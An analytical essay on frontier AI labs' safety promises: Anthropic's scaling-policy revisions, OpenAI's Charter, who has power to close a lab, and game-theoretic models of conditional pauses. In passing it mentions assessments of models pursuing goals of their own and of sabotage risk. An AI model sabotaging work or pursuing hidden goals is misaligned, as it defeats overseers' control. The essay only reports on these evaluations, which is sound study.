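The conditions for a delay are hard to meet. If Anthropic were four months ahead, it could decide that a competitor would "soon" catch up and that its commitment to delay as the leader did not apply. The commitment to match safe competitors applies only if all of them are safe and can prove it. If there were four, and each independently had a 70 per cent chance of meeting that condition, the chance that all four would is 24 per cent. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears and probably the one in which it would lose the most by stopping.

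Anthropic revised the policy four more times in under five months. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, keeps the same three situations. It also includes a passage, added in April, under which the company remains free to pause in other cases and "would strongly consider" doing so. Any company is free to pause, so the passage adds little that anyone could hold Anthropic to.

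The definition of "highly capable" changed more. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all of its researchers and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic said it would not count a case where AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them, but the overall pace stayed constant. This definition is more precise than the February wording, but an outsider would struggle to check it because much of the evidence is inside the company.

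### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic's main reason for revising its promise was a collective action problem, essentially the same one used to justify staying in the race. If a careful developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also reported that danger thresholds had proved much harder to use than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. It noted that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had moved slowly in the meantime. Some of the safeguards that later levels seemed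 to require were more than any single company could provide. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that reliable protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". He said Anthropic was committed to doing as well as its competitors or better if all of them were transparently doing the right thing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that Amodei and Demis Hassabis had recently expressed similar doubts that one company could slow down without help from regulators.

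### Was a promise broken?

The documents partly support Kaplan's denial. Anthropic had reserved the right to amend the policy, followed its own procedure, and announced the change before the promise required it to pause. But withdrawing a promise before it comes due can do the same harm as breaking it. If someone promises in January to lend a friend money in June, and takes the promise back in May, the friend may already have turned down another lender.

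Many people relied on Anthropic's promise, or were at least told they could. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collects their accounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger has since maintained that he was talking about what the conditions were, and that he never said they would not change.

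Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks the new policy is better but concedes that much of the first version, and many statements by staff, made the commitments sound more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. He said this reflected "pretty poor judgement" and that the policy had played some role in recruiting people worried about safety. Thomas also recalled that, from January 2025, staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3. In May, the public version still opened with its commitment not to train dangerous models without safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, the board approved the change only shortly before its release, so the May wording accurately stated official policy. But outsiders reading it could not have known that employees were already discussing a replacement.

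Version 3.0 also hardly seems like the kind of incremental update Anthropic described in 2023. The original exception required an emergency and consultation with governments, whereas the new policy is based on ordinary competition. Anthropic followed its procedure, but it withdrew a commitment it had encouraged people to treat as firm.

### Was the change wise?

People can think Anthropic broke its word and still welcome the new policy. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promise. Mowshowitz likewise prefers an open reversal to a quiet one just before a release.

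Williams and Freund first disliked the change and then warmed to it. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they think was the best of the three. They particularly value the Risk Reports because these also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They had never thought a pause very likely, so its loss matters less to them than to many critics. They still worry that the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

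Williams and Freund report a further argument from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite: if a finding of danger forces a company to pause, its staff have a reason not to make that finding. In an assessment dated 10 February 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. A model with that ability would have crossed a threshold that required Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

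The dates fit two reasonable accounts. Karnofsky could say that the old rule was making it harder to assess models honestly, and a critic could say that Anthropic changed the threshold just as its models reached it. Anthropic did, however, publish a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, as it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic could have dropped the pause and still made other firm promises. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have guaranteed a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Either would have been a fairly small burden. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worried that without the old thresholds, danger might rise slowly and never set off an alarm.

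### What later promises are worth

Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now makes only statements of intent, and asks it to write "intending" where it writes "committed". He sees some value in such statements and expects Anthropic to do better than its policy requires, but he puts more hope in a stand that a lab takes today than in one it says it will take later. The amendment procedure supports that view, because the board can still rewrite the policy after consulting the Trust. The promises in Appendix A are therefore as easy to withdraw as the promise to pause was.

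In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). That reason is very close to the condition for a pause in the 2023 policy, which had been dropped nine months earlier.

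A lab can therefore slow down without a binding promise, at least for a while. Mowshowitz had promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and sacrificed something important by doing so, but a delay until January may be too short to qualify. In the essay announcing these steps, Amodei wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model that looks dangerous. The delay is evidence that Anthropic was willing in November 2026, but a binding promise matters mainly if Anthropic later becomes unwilling.

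### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

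The suggested trigger includes a probability and a deadline, but nobody can measure that probability, and the Charter names no one to estimate it. OpenAI would also have to judge that the other project shared its values, took safety seriously and was ahead, all awkward judgements to make about a competitor. Anthropic is the obvious candidate in 2026, since former OpenAI staff founded it partly over safety and it has been at the front of the race. But OpenAI could decline to assist it because it doubted Anthropic's values or forecasts, or expected to build AGI first, and it would not have to publish its reasoning.

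When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it told investors that the Charter's principles took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. That arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The Charter stayed on OpenAI's website, but its legal weight is now uncertain, and OpenAI has gone on competing with every other frontier lab. If the Charter's promise to stop competing ever applied, it would be when OpenAI had spent the most on the race and was about to lose it. Keeping the promise would then cost close to the value of the whole company.

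### When a rival is careless

Other clauses about rivals let a lab do less. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable protections. Before doing so, it would have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic took a similar approach a year later.

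| Policy | What a rival does | What the lab may or must then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A safe project comes close to success first | Must stop competing and assist |
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor threatens imminent catastrophe | May loosen its rules after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to | May lower its safeguards, but must admit the risk and press for regulation |
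| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Does not adopt similar protections | May leave out some of its own |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must announce it and stay safer than the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All relevant rivals show that they are safe | Must match them, delaying if necessary |

OpenAI's 2025 clause sets a clearer limit than the other clauses that let a lab loosen its safeguards, but the limit depends on how strong the rival's safeguards are. If OpenAI's safeguards stand at 10 on some scale and a careless developer releases a similar model at 4, OpenAI could go down to 5. The requirement not to add meaningfully to the overall risk might prevent this, but the more dangerous the careless model is, the smaller any addition looks beside it. Several labs could each honestly judge their own addition to be small, although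 together they would add a great deal of risk.

### What would make a promise bind

In the earlier example, keeping the promise meant a loss of 10 and breaking it meant a loss of 4. With a written policy, observers may be unable to tell whether the lab broke its promise, and the lab may be able to rewrite the promise before breaking it. Let *K* be the loss from keeping the promise, *B* the loss from being caught breaking it, *p* the chance of being caught, and *A* the loss from openly rewriting the promise. A lab that weighs only these losses will keep its word if *K* is lower than both *pB* and *A*.

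Suppose the lab gains *K* = 10 by continuing and loses *B* = 12 if observers recognise that it broke its promise to stop. If a breach would be obvious, the lab keeps the promise. If the wording is so vague that observers would recognise a breach only half the time, the expected loss falls to 6, and the lab breaks the promise. If the lab can rewrite the promise and lose only 3, it will do that instead, however clear the original wording and however large the penalty for a breach.

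A measurable trigger raises *p*. Anthropic's 2023 policy included several numbers, but the company found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The computing power used in a training run would be much easier to verify, but it is a poorer guide to danger, so a lab that relied on it might stop too early or too late.

An outside judge also raises *p*, since a company has a strong incentive to read its own tests generously. Anthropic has moved a little in this direction. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the reviewers. The reviewers can publish their criticisms, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally decide whether to go ahead. Evaluators working inside the lab would see more, but without some power over that decision, they too could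 only report a breach.

The penalty, *B*, has so far been mostly public anger and lost trust. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that don't follow their published safety frameworks. Delaying a major model by several months could easily cost a leading lab hundreds of times as much. The law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet such requirements, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

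A bar on self-amendment raises *A*, and the lack of one did the most to undo the 2023 promise. But a complete bar would have locked in Anthropic's mistakes, including the testing schedule that led to rushed work. A lab could instead let itself tighten its rules at once but require an outside body's approval or a year's notice to loosen them. If a pause would last ten months, a lab that had to give twelve months' notice couldn't avoid it by starting to amend the rule after the pause began. It could still avoid the pause by giving notice early enough. Anthropic's staff were discussing a replacement for their policy about 13 months before the replacement took effect, so a year's notice might not have saved the promise, though everyone else would have learned of the change a year sooner.

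## Who has the power to close a lab

A founder can resign without anyone's permission, but closing a company requires other people's agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law normally requires a majority of the directors, and then shareholders with a majority of the votes, to approve dissolving a corporation. Selling nearly all of its assets requires the same approvals. Ending frontier training while the business continues is simpler because shareholders don't have to approve it. The chief executive can order it, but a board that disagrees can reverse the order and appoint a new chief executive.

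Staff, suppliers, lenders and governments mostly have no vote. They can still make a closure very expensive, or continue the same work somewhere else.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had unusually complete legal control of a frontier lab. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the commercial company, and investors could not vote them out. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the board's announcement, which accused Altman of not being "consistently candid". Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned that evening.

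Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and the board named Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all OpenAI employees. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. By late Tuesday Altman had a deal to return, and three of those four directors lost their seats.

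The board had not set out to close the company, and an independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute over safety. But according to the staff's letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If they had let that happen, the nonprofit would have kept its legal rights over a company with a tenth of its staff, while Microsoft would have had the other nine-tenths, plus its own data centres and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that week, "We are below them, above them, around them." OpenAI's research would probably have resumed within months at Microsoft, which the nonprofit didn't control.

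This is evidence of what employees threatened to do, since hardly anyone moved in the end. Signing the letter didn't commit anyone to a new job, and it helped bring about the outcome the signatories wanted. Many also hoped to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which the crisis had put in doubt.

The staff were also rallying behind a leader whom the board had removed. If the founder closed the lab, the staff would have no obvious person to follow. Most would probably still go to competitors, but they would spread across several instead of joining one. A scattered team takes longer to become productive again than one that moves together, so a closure led by the founder might delay the work longer than the board's could have.

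### OpenAI's three structures

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a commercial arm to raise money and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could still make $1 billion, so the cap did little to weaken investors' interest in keeping the company going.

The October 2025 restructuring removed the caps and turned the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to Stokel-Walker, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of it and can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.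 But this authority applies to releases, and a lab can train a model and use it internally for months without releasing it.

On paper, then, the foundation could appoint directors willing to end frontier work. Ending that work would destroy most of the foundation's own wealth, since its stake would be worth $260 billion at a company valuation of $1 trillion. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit the problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 with no vote on the company's.

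### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated tens of millions of dollars to it, first sued the company in February 2024. He argued, partly on the basis of the founders' early emails, that it had betrayed its founding purpose as a charity. In May 2026 a jury rejected his $150 billion claim (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

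The verdict is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on founding promises, although a single verdict on one donor's claims doesn't establish that they are unenforceable. Few plaintiffs will have as much money as Musk or as much inside knowledge of what the founders said. The case also took more than two years, and even a victory would have come seven months after the restructuring and several generations of models after the first complaint.

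The attorneys general of California and Delaware got more from OpenAI without a trial. They supervise charities, and OpenAI wanted their assurance that they would not oppose its restructuring, so they could ask for conditions in return. A founder who wants a promise to outlast them should probably name someone with a clear legal right to enforce it.

### Who would have to agree at Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware law gives directors wide discretion over this balance and lets only shareholders with a large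 enough holding sue over it.

Public benefit corporation status would probably do more to help directors who wanted to stop than to force reluctant ones to stop. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), gives the example of Musk's bid for Twitter. The price was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could take that concern into account. But Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop AI, so a shareholder might argue that the company can't serve that purpose by giving up development. The directors could answer that the purpose covers only responsible development, and that none was possible. No court has had to choose between these readings.

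Two groups control Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders can elect the other three because its single special share carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trustees choose their own successors for renewable one-year terms. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined this way in June.

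The trustees can't order a halt themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. But the trustees could elect four directors who would stop frontier training, even if every founder objected. The founders' three directors would need the vote of one of the trust's four to stop it. Dissolving the company appears to require both the trust's directors, for the board vote, and the founders' share, for the shareholder vote, so either group could block it.

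No single founder controls the founders' share. Unless a majority of the founders agree on how to vote, the share is split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Suppose three founders want to dissolve the company, three don't and one abstains. If 90 per cent of the ordinary votes go against dissolution, so will 90 per cent of the founders' share. The share also disappears once the company has had fewer than three of its founders for 90 days. Founders who cut all ties to make their exit credible would therefore give up their say over whether the lab closes.

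It is harder to tell how secure the trust's own power is. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. Earlier that month, the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the company's charter as it stood before the listing. Under that charter, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholder. But Anthropic said in 2023 that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

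If so, the trust might not be able to keep the lab closed against its employees' wishes. OpenAI's staff had no formal vote in 2023 but still got the board's decision reversed. Anthropic's employees have a special class of shares that lets them vote on certain matters, so they could resist partly through the company's own rules.

### Public shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. They sold for $83 each and closed at $88.91 on 20 November. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. Public investors share the remaining 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so they can't outvote the founders. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, but their shares carry no general vote.

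The listing still makes an exit harder. Securities law requires a listed company to disclose major events promptly and forbids insiders to trade on them beforehand, so a founder has less room to prepare a closure quietly. Investors who lose money can also sue, arguing that the company misled them. Anthropic has some protection because it warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a passage that Nolan (2026) highlights in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But Mowshowitz interprets the same filing to mean that Anthropic plans to have AI improve itself, expects to lose to its rivals otherwise, and won't slow the frontier alone. Shareholders suing over a closure would surely cite that plan against the company.

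Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the price on 20 November, and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. If closing the lab made the shares worthless, a founder who had not yet given any away would lose about $4 billion personally, and the causes they support would lose $17 billion. The pledge therefore makes closure less costly to a selfish founder than it would otherwise be, but it gives a generous one a further reason to keep the company going. (A founder who simply wants to leave can eventually sell on the open market and go, which makes a resignation easier and a weaker signal of motive.)

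### Creditors and governments

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has. Zinner puts its commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after 30 September. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand when it filed. The $117 billion from the share sales brings that to $248 billion, about 28 per cent of the commitments. If the lab closed, it would have no revenue to cover the rest, and would still owe it unless suppliers released it from its contracts or found other customers for the capacity.

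Suppliers also have some influence well before a closure. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A lab that slowed down and lost customers might therefore also lose financing. Notes from the chipmaker Broadcom let Anthropic borrow to pay rent on chips, with 9 per cent interest added to the debt instead of being due in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion and paid nothing back for three years, it would owe about $54 billion. Zinner stresses that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

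A company that dissolves must provide for its creditors before its shareholders receive anything, and its trained models may be the most valuable things it can sell. A founder who intends to delete them would have to do so while the company could still pay its debts. Deleting them later would invite lawsuits from creditors, and a bankruptcy court might sell the models to a rival before the founder could delete them.

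Governments could also intervene. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government took a special share that lets the president block certain plant closures. The government could seek similar rights over an AI lab it considered vital to national security, perhaps in return for loans or contracts. American law also lets it block a sale to a foreign buyer. It is much less clear how any government could compel researchers to keep making progress for a company whose leaders wanted to stop.

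### What happens to the lab's assets

A founder who wants to leave can resign, sell the company, close it, turn it into a safety institute or give it to a public body. The table shows how each option would likely affect the staff, the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing contracts.

| The founder | Staff | Model weights | Computing contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
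| Resigns | Nearly all stay | The lab keeps them | Continue |
| Sells the company | Most join the buyer | The buyer gets them | The buyer takes them over or renegotiates |
| Closes it | Competitors hire most of them | The lab deletes them, or creditors press for a sale | Suppliers claim what they are owed and look for new tenants |
| Turns it into a safety institute | Some safety researchers stay; many others leave | The institute keeps them for study | The institute must pay its way out of most of them |
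| Gives it to a public body | Some stay, probably for lower pay | The government decides how to use them | The government pays or renegotiates |

The last three rows are largely guesswork, because no leading lab has tried any of those options. The contracts make a safety institute a difficult option, though it sounds like the natural choice for a founder who thinks frontier models are too dangerous to build but worth studying. An institute that spent $1 billion a year on computing, a generous budget for a research body, would need about a seventieth of the computing Anthropic must pay for in the next year.

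A public body could afford more, and a founder might trust it more than a competitor. But the founder would have no control over what later governments did with the models, and a government that thinks pausing is too risky might use them to develop AI faster.

A lab that closes would leave rivals the least to use by deleting its model weights, provided that no one else has rights to them. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs until 2032 under terms announced with the 2025 restructuring. If OpenAI closed before then, Microsoft might be able to keep using models that OpenAI had judged too dangerous.

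### Devices that could bind a successor

A founder who can't or won't close the lab might try to restrict whoever runs it next. The first device in the table is a veto share, which lets its owner block particular decisions without owning much of the company. The second is a covenant, a condition in a loan or other financing agreement that gives the lender rights if the borrower breaks it.

| Device | How it could work | Main weakness | Tested? |
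|---|---|---|---|
| Veto share | An outside body can block new frontier training | A successor may move the weights and staff to another company | Against takeovers and plant closures, but not AI training |
| Financing covenant | Frontier training makes a large loan repayable at once | The borrower can repay the loan, or the lender can waive the condition | Common for debt, but untested for stopping AI work |
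| Purpose written into the charter | Directors must follow it after control changes | It leaves them wide discretion | Barely tested at companies this large |
| Deletion of weights | A successor has to train a new model | The staff still know how | Untested at a frontier lab |

The trust's special share at Anthropic resembles a veto share but works less directly, through the choice of directors. The charter that loops describes also required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. A true veto would have to cover such transfers too. Otherwise a successor could obey a ban on training but sell the weights to a company that had never agreed to one.

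Other parts of Anthropic's structure would slow a hostile successor. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that once the founders' share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size, with each director serving three years. If only one group came up for election each year, a newcomer would need at least two annual elections to replace a majority. Even if someone outside the trust obtained its special share, directors would have to follow the rules on the company's public purpose. But that purpose includes developing AI, so it would hardly stop them from returning to the race.

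Lenders want their money back, so most would prefer a covenant that requires a lab to increase its earnings over one that forbids it to build its next product. A charitable foundation might lend on unusual terms, but the restriction would last only as long as the loan. A successor that had borrowed $5 billion and expected a new model to bring in $50 billion would repay the loan and start training.

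Contracts can't do much to keep the staff out of the race either. California, where both companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. But if an owner sells a business and promises not to compete with the buyer, the state can enforce that promise within certain limits. A founder who sells can therefore make a stronger legal promise to stay out than one who resigns, but the lab would continue under the buyer.

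## Promises to stop if rivals stop

A founder who won't close a lab alone can promise to stop if rivals stop too. A lab loses less by keeping this promise than by keeping an unconditional one. In the earlier game, two labs get 4 each if both stop and 2 each if both race. If its rival races, a lab that keeps an unconditional promise to stop gets 0, while a lab that promised to stop only if its rival does continues racing and gets 2.

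A conditional promise is also easier to believe, because a lab has to keep it only after its rival has stopped. If racing against a stopped lab is worth 3, the lab will then want to keep its promise. An unconditional promise may require the lab to stop while the rival is still racing, when the lab would do better to break it. But if racing against a stopped lab is worth 5, observers should doubt the conditional promise as well, because the lab would still be tempted to get ahead even though the condition protects it from being left behind.

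### How a condition becomes an excuse

A promise that its maker will probably never have to keep reveals little about them. If an insincere founder would lose 10 units by stopping, and there is a 2 per cent chance that every rival stops, the expected loss from the promise is only 0.2 units. The founder would make it in return for a little goodwill. As long as one rival keeps going, sincere and insincere founders train the same models, and observers can't tell them apart.

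The founder may also have some control over the condition. If it requires "everyone" to stop, one company that refuses frees all the others from their promises. Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy has this weakness, since its commitment to match safe competitors applies only if all of them can show that they are safe. A founder could also demand more certainty that rivals aren't cheating than any inspector can provide, or praise an international agreement while the company's lobbyists oppose the laws it would need.

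A promise to stop if rivals stop is harder to use as an excuse for continuing if it names the rivals and specifies what evidence would show that they had stopped. The founder's efforts to get rivals to stop are better evidence of motive than the promise itself, especially if those efforts are expensive or involve letting outsiders into the lab.

If two labs each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can race forever without breaking their promises, even if their founders are sincere.

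### Contracts that wait for enough signatures

An assurance contract avoids this deadlock by binding each party only once enough others have signed. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

Suppose two labs can sign an assurance contract, enforceable in court, that requires them to stop only if both sign. If both sign, both stop and each gets 4. If B refuses, both race and A gets 2 whether or not it signed. Racing while B stops would be worth 5 to A, but A can't get that by refusing, because B would then be free to race too. Signing is therefore never worse for A than refusing. With a bare conditional promise, A would still be tempted to break the promise and race once B stopped.

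With more labs, much depends on how many signatures the contract requires. Suppose each of five labs has a 70 per cent chance of signing, independently of the others. A contract that needs all five signatures has a 17 per cent chance of taking effect, and one that needs only four has a 53 per cent chance. But if four are enough, a lab that expects the other four to sign can stay out and race against them. A contract that needs every signature may never take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which requires ratification by 44 named countries, opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force.

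### From Davos to December

Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei made the simplest version of this promise at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, when both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Under that condition, any one competitor could prevent the pause by refusing to join.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* made the condition more specific. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who lead internal research and policy at the company, published it on 4 June (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic proposed "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing development, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The leading labs would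 have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had complied. The magazine found that the proposal gave few details.

Olson and Schechner add in the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic expected cheating to be harder to stop than under nuclear treaties, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". It also warned that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Anthropic planned to discuss verification with policymakers and researchers, so it took on at least some of the work of making its condition possible to meet. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

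In September, Amodei set out a plan in three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
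3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else and asked governments to require it of other companies. That step doesn't slow AI development by itself. The two steps that would slow it both depend on other people, though the evaluators would make it easier for those people to trust Anthropic.

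Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had already objected that China won't pause. This is a strong objection to the US pausing alone, but a conditional promise would not require the US to pause if China refused. If Bessent is right, the condition would not be met, but nobody can test his prediction without making China an offer. A Chinese official could also cite his remark as evidence that the US won't pause.

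By December, Amodei largely agreed with Bessent about the odds. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that, in a post on 6 December, Amodei said the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chance of China joining "very low", then added, "but we should try". He thought a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety. He considered it more realistic for democracies to constrain China through export controls and tighter security, and for China to limit its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party.

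A week earlier, Amodei had called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A pause that included China would meet that concern, so the two statements conflict less than they appear to. But by Amodei's own estimate, the condition for the December promise will almost certainly never be met, so the promise is very little evidence of what Anthropic would give up.

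Anthropic's unconditional steps are better evidence. The company now waits 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors. It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's argument that this delay is substantial when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In the same passage, Amodei says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

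Some critics want America to pause AI research before it negotiates with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project that America should pause as soon as possible to buy time and "signal seriousness to China". If China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead.

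Under Amodei's plan, training continues until China agrees, whereas under Lifland's it stops unless the talks fail. If training stops during the talks, the leader loses part of its lead, but China has a reason to believe the offer. China might still not believe it, just as Soviet officials disbelieved America's renunciation of biological weapons.

### When two labs would both rather slow down

Labs could also promise one another to slow down instead of stopping. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh completed in September 2026, studies when two profit-seeking firms would keep to a slower pace without government help. Unlike the firms in *Racing to Ruin*, each can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time.

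A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and other preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The firms face a hazard of a disaster that would permanently end both their profits only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit at a yearly rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*, so each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β* when both race.

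Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ*, the firms discount future profits at rate *r*, and both start exactly on the threshold with a profit of 1 a year. If both pace, they move at speed *g* and face no danger. Their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*), which makes each firm worth

1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

If both race, profits grow at *α* − *β*, but the hazard reduces their expected value at rate *λ*. Each firm is then worth

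1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

Joint pacing is at least as good when the first denominator is no larger than the second:

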